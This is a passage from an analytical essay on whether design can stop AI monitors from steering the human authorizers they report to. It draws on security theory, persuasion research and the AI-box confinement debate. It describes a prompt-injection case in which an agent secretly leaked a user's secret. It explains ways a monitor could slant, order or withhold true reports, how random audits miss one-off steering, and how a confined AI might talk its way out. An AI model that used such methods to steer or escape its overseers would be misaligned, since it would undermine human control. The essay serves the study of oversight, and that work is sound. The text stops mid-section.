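# Whether technical design can close the influence channels that run through human judgment

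## AI monitors, human authorizers and the influence channel between them

An AI monitor is an AI system that observes activity and reports apparent problems or recommends a response to people. It may watch customers' accounts for fraud, a company's network for intrusions, or other AI systems for signs that they are exceeding their instructions. Often the monitor cannot act on its findings and instead reports to an authorizer, the person or body with the power to decide what to do about them.

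Engineers have good tools for restricting what a monitor can read and for recording what it sends. But a monitor's report is useful only if it can change a decision, and that gives the monitor some power over the decision. An influence channel is any way in which a monitor's choice of what, how or when to report changes how likely an authorizer is to make a particular decision. Computer security, economics and the psychology of advice all bear on whether technical design can close such a channel, and people who disagree about the answer often mean different things by "close".

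### Detecting, recommending, authorizing, executing

Suppose a company runs an online service and some of its accounts send spam or defraud other users. An AI monitor reviews the accounts and refers suspicious ones to a duty officer, who decides whether to suspend them. This takes four separate jobs: detecting from the records that an account looks abusive, recommending a course of action to the officer, authorizing the suspension, and executing it, for instance by blocking the login. In the simplest version, the monitor detects and recommends, the officer authorizes, and ordinary software executes.

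A monitor can easily end up doing more than one of these jobs. An alert with a large "suspend" button under it is a recommendation, even if its text is only descriptive. If the company adds a rule that suspends an account automatically when the officer hasn't replied within an hour, then on a busy night the monitor also authorizes suspensions, even if that is officially the officer's job.

OpenAI divides the work similarly when it looks for users who may be planning violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers read flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time, because an automated flag may miss intent or nuance. They can dismiss the case, escalate it for more detailed review, or find an offence that warrants a ban.

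In a newer OpenAI system, the people who receive an alert do not see the conversations behind it. OpenAI previewed the system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026 for business customers whose prompts it does not retain. The system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, returns limited safety signals without exposing prompts or responses to staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) adds that the signal indicates the type of activity and can inform enforcement decisions, and that customers who want to appeal can share information from their own systems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that it was unclear at the preview how the system would handle false positives. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety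 system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. Retention reduces the customer's privacy somewhat, but it leaves material against which a person could check an alert. Someone who has only the signal must decide how far to trust it, so a design that protects the customer's privacy better may also make the authorizer more dependent on the monitor.

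### What cryptography can guarantee about a monitor

A monitor that reads private accounts raises privacy concerns, and much of the technical work starts there. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general vocabulary for systems that enforce rules about who learns what, when, and what they may do with it. Input privacy lets a party process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. Output privacy prevents the recipient of a result from inferring the data behind it. Verification lets the recipient check where the inputs came from and whether the processing ran as promised, and flow governance determines who may change the rules. Such tools could let the monitor in the duty officer's company scan messages that no employee can open, and pass on only a finding.

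Other tools establish which program did the scanning. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the machine's own operator. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it loaded, and an outsider compares this with the expected fingerprint. *Beyond Training* (2026), in its taxonomy of controls on AI models in use, explains that a verifier could use this technique to confirm that a specific model produced a given output. It rates the technique as near-term because the hardware exists but the large vendors' interfaces do not yet offer it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the idea to an AI system that assesses applications for public grants. It cites a Microsoft service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software around it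 and the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions.

A third kind of guarantee concerns the messages that leave. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system called CORDE on the principle that a user's data either stays inside the protected environment or leaves on the record. Before anything goes out, the AI service sends a ledger the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. It waits for confirmation that the entry has joined the log, and only then transmits. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents make many calls to outside services, these declarations added 0.44% to the time a task took. (Accounts of the vendors' progress differ. *Beyond Training* found no documentation of confidential inference from OpenAI or Anthropic, while Shiina and colleagues list efforts under way at both.)

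One demonstration of CORDE shows how such a record can help. A user shared a secret with an AI agent, told it not to disclose the secret, and later asked for a cafe's opening hours. The web page that the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to an outside address without telling the user. The agent sent the secret and reported only the opening hours. The outgoing request was still in the log, so the user could discover the leak and demand an investigation. CORDE did not prevent the leak, a task its designers leave to other defences.

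They also put recipients' later use of disclosed data outside the system's scope. Trask and colleagues call the general reason the copy problem. Once someone has shared information, the recipient typically faces no further technical limit on how she uses it, although law or social pressure may still restrain her. The same is true of how she interprets it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a 2026 proposal for making AI services more transparent, would attest the model, the serving code, and the policies that sample and filter the model's output, but it still leaves independent auditors to judge whether the attested configuration matches the behaviour that the provider declared.

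Suppose all these guarantees hold for the account monitor. It read only what it was allowed to read, the approved model ran with the approved instructions, and the log holds each alert word for word. The officer reads an alert that opens with the account's links to a known fraudster, and she suspends the account. She would have waited if an equally accurate alert had opened with the owner's long, clean history. The guarantees hold in both cases because they cover the data only until the officer reads it, and the choice of opening affects her decision after that.

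### The influence channel and its forms

The definition of an influence channel becomes more exact with a little notation. Let *x* stand for the facts about an account and *r* for the report that the monitor sends. The channel is open for that account if the monitor could have sent some other report *r′* about the same *x*, or no report at all, such that

P(suspend | *x*, *r′*) ≠ P(suspend | *x*, *r*).

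A natural measure of the channel's size is the largest difference in the probability of suspension between any two available reports. It is 0 if the officer would act the same way whatever the report said, and 1 if one report makes suspension certain and another rules it out.

The definition holds the facts fixed because the officer's decision should change when the facts about the account change, and a monitor that passes the change along is doing its job. Influence lies in the leeway that remains once the facts are given. "Choice" in the definition therefore means only that the same facts allowed different reports, and it implies nothing about intentions. If the monitor is a simple rule, such as one that refers every account with more than a set number of complaints, the leeway belonged to the person who wrote the rule. If it is a language model, the leeway is spread over its training,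 its instructions and the randomness in its word choice, and possibly nobody can explain why an alert opens as it does.

Economists and political scientists who model persuasion use a similar measure. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) compares what a receiver does after a message with what she would have done without any communication, and counts the message as persuasive if it moves her action toward what the sender wants. The receiver is fully rational, meaning she understands the sender's strategy and updates her beliefs by the laws of probability. If the sender always wants the same action and can freely claim anything, he will send whatever message works best, regardless of the truth. The message then carries no information, so she ignores it. Similarly, an officer who knows that the monitor recommends suspension for every account learns nothing from the recommendation.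 The monitor can influence a careful officer only if she has some reason to believe it, such as a good record of past alerts.

A monitor can use its leeway in several ways. The most obvious is to change the content of the report, by naming one offence rather than another or giving a higher confidence score. It can also frame the same facts differently, since "three complaints this month" and "complaints have tripled" can describe the same account. It can select which true facts go into the report, and it can order them so that the officer reads some first, or put a particular account at the top of her queue. Timing matters too, because an alert that arrives in the last minutes of a shift, or the morning after a fraud scandal, may get a different answer from the same alert on a quiet afternoon. Finally, the monitor can stay silent, not referring an account at all even though it has detected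 something.

A record of outgoing messages captures content and framing well. It also captures order within a message, and timing if each entry includes when the monitor sent it. Selection and silence are harder to capture because they depend on what the monitor left out. To notice that an alert omitted the owner's clean history, an auditor needs the history as well as the alert.

### Covert channels and noninterference

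Computer security researchers have studied a related problem for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs an untrusted program on private data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file that its owner can read, or encode it in the customer's bill. It might also vary its load on the machine so that another program could read a message bit by bit by watching the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these paths into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information at all. Later writers use "covert" more loosely, for storage channels too.

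A monitor's report is much more like the bill than like the machine's load, because everyone knows that it exists and expects it to carry information. A covert channel needs an accomplice who knows the code, but the officer is not an accomplice and reads the alert in plain language. One sentence could both leak information and influence her. A monitor might hide a customer's secret in its choice of synonyms, for someone outside to decode, while the sentence as a whole pushes the officer toward suspension. Stopping the leak would not change the sentence's effect on her.

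Lampson's remedy shows how different the two problems are. Under masking, as he called it, the customer determines everything that the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. This works for a bill, because the customer can compute the charge from published prices, but it cannot work for an alert, because an officer who could determine its contents in advance would have no use for it. For customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson offered a less demanding alternative, which was to limit the capacity of the covert channels.

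He also distinguished leaking from another harm, that the program may not perform as advertised. He saw no general technical solution to this short of certifying the program, but he took some comfort that a dissatisfied customer has the incorrect outputs as evidence. This is less reassuring when a monitor steers an officer by choosing which true facts to report, because the officer then has only correct outputs to show.

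The more formal idea of noninterference comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing that the first group does, with a given set of commands, affects what the second group can see. They modelled the system as an abstract machine that moves from state to state as users issue commands, and that shows each user some output. The test goes like this. Take any history *w* of commands, delete from it every command that the monitor issued, and compare what the officer sees in the two cases. The monitor does not interfere with the officer if, for every history,

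out(officer, *w*) = out(officer, *w* without the monitor's commands).

A working monitor fails the noninterference test by design, because the officer is supposed to see something different when it raises an alarm. Noninterference would rule out influence through the system, since an officer whose screen never varies with the monitor's behaviour cannot respond to that behaviour. Interference does not imply influence, though, because she may ignore the changes the monitor makes to her screen. Goguen and Meseguer meant their approach to cover systems that are partly or even entirely manual, so it can be applied to a system that includes a human officer. But they excluded what people infer from information they are entitled to see, which includes what an officer infers from an alert.

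A later extension, Rushby's (1992) *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, comes closer to what the designers of a monitor want. It covers policies under which information may pass from one part of a system to another only through a named intermediary. Its standard example is an encryption controller, where messages may reach the network only through the encryption device or, for address headers, through a bypass. An analogous policy for account review would let the monitor affect suspensions only through the officer, with no direct path to the software that blocks logins. Engineers could hope to prove that a system obeys this rule, and the proof would be useful because it would show that the monitor cannot carry out suspensions on its own. Rushby notes, however, that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem, and in account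 review the intermediate component is a person reading an alert.

### Capacity in bits and influence on a decision

Engineers measure channels in bits, and one bit is enough to tell two equally likely messages apart. This is the right measure for leaks, since the number of bits limits how much of a secret can get out, but it is a poor guide to influence. Trask and colleagues mention the bomb-sniffing dog as an old device for revealing very little, because it can indicate that a bag is safe and disclose nothing else about the contents. Yet airport staff will clear a hall because of the dog's output, which is close to a single bit. Conversely, a monitor might attach hundreds of pages of technical data to every alert, and those pages won't affect the officer's decision if the officer never opens them.

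A decision between suspending and not suspending an account has only two outcomes, so if the officer follows the monitor, one bit per account gives it complete control. Further bits add nothing to that control, though they may help persuade an officer who would otherwise hesitate. Even a fraction of a bit can give the monitor substantial influence. Suppose that a faulty link randomly flips the monitor's one-bit alert a quarter of the time. Its capacity falls to 1 − H(¼), or about 0.19 bits, where H is the entropy of the random flip. An officer who acts on whatever her screen shows will suspend with probability 0.75 when the monitor sends "abusive" and 0.25 when it sends "fine". The monitor's choice of message still changes the probability of suspension by 0.5, half as much as it would without noise, even though the link has lost about four-fifths of its capacity.

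The number of bits in an alert also doesn't measure its stakes. A one-bit alert that suspends a dormant account has the same capacity as one that shuts down a hospital's payment system. Restricting a monitor to a short list of signals limits what it can disclose and how elaborately it can argue. How much this reduces its influence on the decision depends on what the officer does when a signal arrives.

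### Persuasion, manipulation and automation bias

An AI monitor can influence a human authorizer without scheming, and some of the confusion in this area comes from conflating persuasion, manipulation and automation bias. Persuasion is communication chosen for its effect on someone's belief or decision, whether or not it is true. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or bypassing their reasoning. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when the output isn't meant to persuade.

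*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion more broadly, as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. The definition leaves out intent because it is hard to know whether an AI system has any. The paper's example is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked to check its LaMDA language model for discriminatory language and who became convinced that the model was sentient. Google did not intend to convince him of this. Under the narrower definition, the episode counts as persuasion only if a person or a process such as training selected LaMDA's words for their effect on a listener. If a company trains its monitor on how often officers accept its referrals, for example, the training will favour wordings that officers accept, even though nobody at the company wrote them for that purpose.

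The line between persuasion and manipulation depends partly on what the reader expects. Suppose an alert is accurate but lists only the facts in favour of suspension. The officer can allow for this if she knows that the monitor's alerts give only one side, but the same text misleads her if the company has told her that alerts are balanced summaries.

Automation bias is a tendency in the person who reads a monitor's alerts. If the monitor were replaced with one that found the same accounts but picked its wording at random from a stock of accurate phrases, nothing would select messages for their effect, so there would be no persuasion or manipulation. An officer with automation bias would still accept the alerts too readily, and the influence channel would be as wide as before. Removing a monitor's tendency to persuade is therefore at best a partial answer for designers, and heavy reliance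 on a monitor is not evidence that it persuades anyone.

### Four hard cases

The definition of influence should include true and welcome alarms, even though this makes it look too broad. If a monitor correctly reports that an account is emptying pensioners' savings, the officer suspends the account with relief. She would not have acted without the alarm, so it counts as influence. The definition should cover this case because a false alarm in the same words would reach her by the same route, and she would trust it just as much. Still, it would be strange to call the true alarm's influence a fault. Little observes that when sender and receiver have similar goals, as a well-made monitor and the officer do, doing what the sender wants can be good for the receiver. A design that blocked every such alarm would leave the officer without a useful monitor.

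If the monitor sends the officer only a list of accounts ranked by risk, with no comment or recommendation, the ranking can still influence her. The order doesn't matter if she gives every account equal attention, but if her shift ends halfway down the list, the ranking has determined which accounts nobody examines. Burtell and Woodside include recommender systems, which put some posts or videos ahead of others, among their present-day examples of AI persuasion, and a bare ranking of posts contains no more assertions than a bare ranking of accounts.

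A monitor that never reports anything, whatever it finds, has no influence on an officer who knows this, for the same reason that a constant recommendation has none. But if a monitor usually raises alarms, its silence about one account can influence her. As Little proves, a rational receiver's beliefs, averaged over the messages she might receive, must equal her prior belief. So if an alert would raise the officer's suspicion of an account, the absence of an alert must lower it. Silence from a working monitor therefore reassures her, whereas having no monitor would not. The effect is stronger if she looks only at referred accounts, since the question of suspending the others never comes up. A monitor that crashed overnight also reassures her if she has not heard about the crash. By the definition, the crash is a failure and not an exercise of influence, because the monitor had no other report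 to send, but she cannot tell the crash from a decision to withhold a report.

The last case is an officer who has followed every one of the monitor's recommendations for a year. She may be willing to suspend any account it names. If so, its influence over her is as large as it can be, and the monitor determines what happens even though she has the authority to decide. But she may instead have investigated each account from scratch and found every time that the monitor was right. She would then have reached the same decisions without its recommendations, so it had no influence over those decisions, although it may still have chosen which accounts she investigated. Her rate of agreement would be the same either way. Under the definition, the test is what she does when the monitor reports something different about the same account. A company could run this test by planting a few referrals that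 it knows to be wrong and seeing whether she rejects them.

### Five senses of "closed"

The influence channel is also what makes a monitor useful, so saying that a design "closes" it means something more specific than that the channel is gone. People use the phrase to make at least five different claims.

| Sense of "closed" | What has to be true | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | The decision does not depend on the monitor's output | The authorizer loses the monitor's help with that decision |
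| Unrewarded | The monitor gains nothing by steering | Errors, habits of wording and automation bias still move the decision |
| Bounded | The effect on the decision has a stated limit | Steering continues up to the limit |
| Exposed | Steering leaves evidence that others find | The harm may come before anyone looks |
| Corrected | Other information offsets the steering before anyone acts | The other information may share the monitor's gaps |

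To eliminate the channel, the officer would have to examine every account, or a sample that the monitor had no part in drawing. Hiding the text of the alert from her is not enough if the monitor still decides which accounts she sees. Exposing the channel requires someone to read the log and recognise steering when it occurs. In the demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, the user discovered the leak by inspecting the record. Bounding the channel requires a limit on the monitor's effect on the decision, and limiting the format of its report does not achieve that.

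Private Safety Processing shows how the senses differ in a real design. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined signal, which restricts what the monitor can disclose, but there is no stated limit on how much that signal can influence an enforcement decision. The customer can appeal with information of its own. An appeal made before OpenAI acts may correct a mistaken signal in the table's sense. A later appeal may reveal the mistake and restore access, but the customer will already have lost the service for a time.

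Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its influence channel is closed. An engineer at the duty officer's company might consider it closed because every alert is recorded, and auditors who read the record each week have twice caught the monitor using slanted wording and had it changed. A lawyer for a shopkeeper might consider it open because the officer suspended the shopkeeper's account on a Monday after one of those slanted alerts, and the business had failed by the time the auditors met. Going over the audit records or the shopkeeper's story again would not settle the disagreement, because the engineer requires only that someone detect steering when it happens, while the lawyer requires that something offset it before the officer acts.

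## The argument that the channel cannot be closed

The shopkeeper's lawyer objects to one company's arrangements. A broader objection is that no arrangement could close the channel, because any machine worth consulting can influence the people who consult it. This argument predates AI monitors and comes from a debate over whether people could safely confine a machine much cleverer than themselves to answering their questions.

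### Confinement and helpful advice

Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, expected superhuman machines but argued that physical confinement or built-in rules would let people examine a machine's results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". In his example, you are locked in your own house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year of your thinking takes about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

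The prisoner escapes through advice alone. The masters follow the advice because it helps them, and they fail to foresee that it will also release the prisoner. A complete record of the conversation might contain only good advice. But Vinge assumed that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters cannot work out what the advice will lead to before they follow it. Much of the later dispute concerns those two assumptions.

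### The AI-box games

Many people who hear Vinge's story reply that they would refuse to let the prisoner out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, began testing that reply with a role-play. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could release it. They chatted privately by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released him by the end, Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper a small sum.

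Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and won both games. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he described three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release him. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, for a total of three wins in five games. Stuart Armstrong gives the same score in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), but says the reward was $10 in all five games, which does not fit Yudkowsky's own account. The difference matters because, in Yudkowsky's account, one gatekeeper released him despite standing to lose thousands of dollars.

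After the second game Yudkowsky published a set of rules, some of which help the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and only a voluntary release counts. The AI player does not win if the gatekeeper types the release by mistake or accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep up the conversation and may not consult friends. If he runs a test within the game, the AI player supplies the result, and if he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

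The games do show that a person's confidence that she would refuse is weak evidence that she will. The first two gatekeepers had both said that they could hardly imagine any words that would persuade them, and both let Yudkowsky out. But we can learn very little from the games about how often persuasion succeeds, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of the public, which they were not, three releases in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The rules also forbid either player to reveal what happened without the other's consent, so outsiders cannot tell what persuaded the three who gave in.

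Others have played the game since. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. One commenter points out that a real gatekeeper could call an argument plausible, think about it overnight and ask other people, none of which the game allows. Yudkowsky had suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who can release the AI but has no right to, and left them for others to try. His own games therefore don't test the safeguards that an organisation would normally put around an important decision.

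Another difference makes the duty officer easier to influence than a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper starts the game determined to refuse, whereas the officer comes to work expecting to suspend accounts when the monitor gives her good reason. A monitor that favoured suspending a particular account would have no such determination to overcome.

### Leakproof worlds and question-answering machines

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put the argument in its most general form in *The Singularity*. He considered a plan to build advanced AI inside a simulated world and let nothing out until people had checked that it was benign. He concluded that a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless". For the AI to be useful or even interesting, it must have some effect on us. At a minimum we must observe it, and when we do, some information passes from its world into ours.

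Chalmers then added that the people who built the simulated world can presumably give the AI more access to the real one, and that many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so. An AI that can talk to them could offer to cure diseases or to save people who will otherwise die within days. He thought that getting released would be straightforward for what he called AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Such a system could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Even without a conversation, it could learn enough from human texts to behave, under observation, in whatever way would make the observers let it out. Designers would therefore have to keep information about people from leaking in, but even the design of the simulated world would contain clues.

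The first step, that a useful system must affect its users, is true even of a calculator. The second is a much stronger claim, because whether a system can get whatever it wants from its users depends on how capable it is and on whether it wants anything. Chalmers concludes only that *if* the system wants to escape, it almost certainly will.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways to control an AI that is closer to a monitor, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. In a companion paper, Armstrong considers restricting the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". He expects this to slow down any attempt to persuade people, but notes that the oracle could still influence them through the content of its answers. He also worries that people might become so dependent on an oracle that they would not dare to switch it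 off, whatever it did.

Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors, returned to the problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom distinguishes physical containment from limits on the flow of information. He doubts that either can isolate a system perfectly, because human gatekeepers can be manipulated and any interaction with a person compromises the isolation. He sees a dilemma in weakening the AI instead, since too much weakening leaves only ordinary software and too little may let the AI overcome the handicap. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, his view of confinement is that an AI must interact with the world to be useful and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

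### The argument in four premises

Chalmers recommends setting out speculative arguments as premises and a conclusion, because opponents can then see what they have to deny and what denying it would cost them. These writers were thinking of superintelligence rather than account review, but their reasoning can be adapted to a monitor:

1. A monitor is worth having only if some output would change a decision.
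2. Whatever selects such outputs has some power over the decision.
3. The authorizer cannot check every output, or she would not need the monitor.
4. A capable monitor with a stake in the decision will select outputs for their effect.

The premise about usefulness is nearly a theorem of decision theory. Let *u*(*a*, *x*) measure how well an action *a* turns out when the facts about an account are *x*. The value of the monitor's reports to the officer is

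V = E[ max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *x*) | *r*] ] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *x*)].

The first term is what she can expect if she chooses the best action after reading each report *r*. The second is the best she can expect with no report. If the same action is best whatever the report contains, the two terms are equal and V is zero. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 accounts are abusive and that she suspends an account when she thinks abuse is at least 50% likely. Without a report, she thinks each account is 30% likely to be abusive and suspends none. If even the monitor's most alarming report could raise that to only 45%, she would still suspend none, so V would be zero.

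A monitor can be useful without changing the officer's decisions, because it can deter abuse or keep records for a court. Even then, it is useful because somebody's decision might depend on its output. It deters abusers only if they expect its reports to lead to suspensions, and a court's records inform a judge's decision.

A thermometer is a better counterexample to the premise about selection. It changes people's decisions about what to wear, yet nobody would say it has power over them. A working thermometer can give only one reading at each temperature, and a monitor that applied a fixed rule could likewise give only one report on each conversation. But companies want an AI monitor largely for judgments that nobody can reduce to a rule, such as whether a message is a threat or a joke between friends. Several reports on the same conversation can then be reasonable, and something in the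 monitor has to determine which one the officer reads.

Together these two premises show only that some influence remains, though people usually conclude more from the argument. A monitor that words its accurate alerts at random still affects what the officer does, but in no consistent direction, and nobody could use it to get a chosen account suspended. The argument also needs the premises about checking and about a stake to show that someone can exploit the influence. An officer who checked everything, including what the monitor had left out, would catch the attempts of a monitor with a stake to steer her. If she checked nothing, she would pass on the monitor's mistakes, perhaps with serious consequences, but nobody would be steering her unless the monitor or someone behind it had a stake.

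### Checking can be cheaper than finding

Drexler was optimistic because he hoped people could examine a machine's results before using them, and often they can. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but multiplying them together to confirm the answer takes almost none. Account review is somewhat similar. Suppose the company has 50,000 accounts, the monitor refers 1,000 of them, and a thorough review takes ten minutes. The officer and her colleagues could check every referral in about 167 hours, but reviewing every account would take them more than 8,300. They need the monitor but can still check everything it sends them, so the premise about checking is false as worded.

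A narrower version of the argument holds. By reviewing the referrals, the staff learn nothing about the 49,000 accounts that the monitor did not refer. To check those, they would have to do the search that the monitor was supposed to spare them. Some claims are also harder to check than others. The officer can confirm in seconds that two accounts share a payment card, but she might spend days on a claim that someone is planning violence and still be unsure. Some designs, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, also withhold the evidence that she would need.

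Armstrong proposes a way to check an oracle without reviewing all its answers. People would ask it only questions that they could answer themselves given enough time, and would then test a random sample of its answers. They must choose the sample after the oracle answers, because an oracle that could predict which answers they would test might be truthful only in those. He suggests that a thousand tests would give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions people asked. This is statistically sound, since if all thousand answers prove correct, the true error rate is very probably below 0.3%.

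An error rate is an average, however, and someone who wants to exploit a monitor may care about only one account. If auditors review 50 of every 1,000 alerts at random, and the monitor slants 20 of them, the chance that the auditors review at least one slanted alert is about 64%. If it slants just one, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore much better at revealing repeated steering than at catching a single, well-chosen exception. They also depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad answer. Danaher reports that Bostrom doubts whether people could tell if a superintelligent system's results were good for them.

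### A monitor may have no stake

Vinge's prisoner wants to get out of the house, but a monitor doesn't need any comparable desire. A formula that scores accounts for fraud, for example, has no preference about who loses access. Armstrong mentions a proposal to adjust the goals of even a very capable oracle so that it is indifferent to how its answers affect people. He also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. Groups with opposed values would disagree about what an autonomous AI should do but agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

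The monitor's stake is the most promising place to attack the argument, since without one the monitor has no reason to select outputs for their effect. But a monitor can acquire something that works like a stake even if nobody intended it. Armstrong warns that an oracle trained on human feedback will learn which responses make reward more likely and will build a model of the people who give the reward. The training meant to make it helpful would also teach it social engineering. His point applies to any monitor rewarded in training when officers accept its referrals. The agreement he expects about oracles may also be insufficient, because two people who both want accurate alerts can still disagree about which accurate fact should come first.

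The stake may also belong to someone else. Bostrom separates the problem of getting an AI to do what its developers want from the more familiar problem of getting the developers to do what their sponsors want. A supplier paid for each suspension would want the monitor's alerts to be persuasive and could tune them that way, even if the monitor itself were indifferent. A manager whose bonus depends on low fraud figures could also tune them. An outsider with a stake, such as a shopkeeper's competitor, could file false complaints in the hope that the monitor would pass them on, much as the AI agent in the demonstration by Shiina and colleagues was misused through the hidden instruction on the web page.

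Competition makes the channel harder to close. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so people would go on to develop the more dangerous kind. He offered no evidence for this, and a monitor is a much more modest product. Still, a supplier whose monitor had learned to write alerts that officers accept could advertise a higher acceptance rate than a rival whose monitor had not, and a buyer might well take that rate as a sign of accuracy.

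The premise about a stake should therefore be reworded to say that someone's interests, or the rewards the monitor had in training, can affect which outputs it selects, even if the monitor itself wants nothing. This version is harder to deny, but it also helps designers, because they can look for each of these influences and try to remove it.

### Human analysts have the same power

The first three premises apply to people as well as machines. A company that employs a human analyst to find abusive accounts wants her reports to change decisions and cannot redo all her work. She might also have a stake in the outcome, such as a grudge or a possible promotion. If the argument proved that AI monitors were intolerable, it would prove the same about analysts, surveyors and medical specialists, all of whom people rely on.

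Economists call this the principal-agent problem: one person acts for another, but knows more than she does and has his own interests. In Danaher's example, a man hired to find someone a house wants his fee and will not have to live there. People handle such problems with incentives and oversight, as when a company pays its managers partly in shares. The economist Robin Hanson takes this approach to AI. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 13*, he thinks it is more important for AIs to keep the peace through the same institutions as we do than to have the right values. He suggests that we trust our neighbours because they share these institutions with us, not because we are sure they share our values.

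Chalmers replies to Hanson that a system much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Bostrom likewise considers controlling a superintelligent AI a unique problem, unlike the ordinary control problem between sponsors and engineers. These arguments are strong for the systems they describe but have little force for the account monitor, because the company can retrain it or switch it off.

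A more modest reply is that institutions rely on facts about human analysts that may not hold for a monitor. An analyst can lose her job or her reputation, and a company with twenty analysts can compare their referrals and ask why one refers so many accounts from the same town. Armstrong notes that people need to train an AI in a skill only once and can then copy it as often as they like. Twenty copies of one monitor will tend to slant their reports in the same way, so comparing them would reveal little. The company could use different monitors, or keep a few human analysts for comparison, but it would have to plan for differences that arise among human analysts without planning.

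The comparison with analysts shows that an organisation can function despite an influence channel, but not that it can close one. Institutions that cope with a biased analyst do so by exposing her bias or correcting for it, and her reports still affect decisions.

### An open channel can be small

Suppose that the most slanted alert the monitor could send about any account changes the probability of suspension by at most two percentage points. The channel is open, as the premises about usefulness and selection require. Yet if the monitor slanted its alerts about all 1,000 accounts in the same direction, it would change the expected number of suspensions by at most 20. Those 20 people might have good reason to complain, but the company could treat the harm as an error rate and weigh it against the abuse that the monitor prevents.

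Writers on confinement had a reason to disregard the size of the effect on each decision. Their gatekeeper faces a single decision that she may never be able to reverse, and the prisoner can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Most account reviews are different, because each suspension is a separate decision and the company can restore an account that it suspended by mistake. A review is more like confinement when the decision is hard to undo and the monitor can raise the same matter repeatedly, for example by referring one account every night until some officer agrees to close it for good. The overall effect can then be large even if the effect on each decision is small.

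Chalmers and Armstrong both still saw value in confinement despite this argument. Armstrong held that imperfect precautions are still useful, since a well-designed physical box would leave persuasion as the oracle's only way out. Chalmers thought confining AI++ might be hopeless but saw better prospects for earlier systems. He expected at least an initial period in which people could observe them without giving them control over our world, and he considered this almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies.

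His advice for that period, however, was to avoid communicating with the systems and to minimise the information about people that reaches them. A monitor's designers cannot follow either part, because the monitor has to read what customers write to one another and is useless unless it communicates with the officer. They can still apply his point that the danger grows with what the system is able to do, and ask how much leeway a particular monitor has to influence the officer. Requiring it to report only the truth would still leave it some leeway. How much depends on what the officer believes before she reads the report and how sure she has to be before she acts.

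## How far true reports can steer a rational decision-maker

Suppose the supplier of the account monitor earns a fee for every account the duty officer suspends. The monitor never reports anything false, and the officer knows about the fee and draws exactly the conclusions the evidence supports. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that the supplier can still gain even though the officer takes its motive into account, and showed how to calculate the maximum gain.

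### A sender who chooses the test

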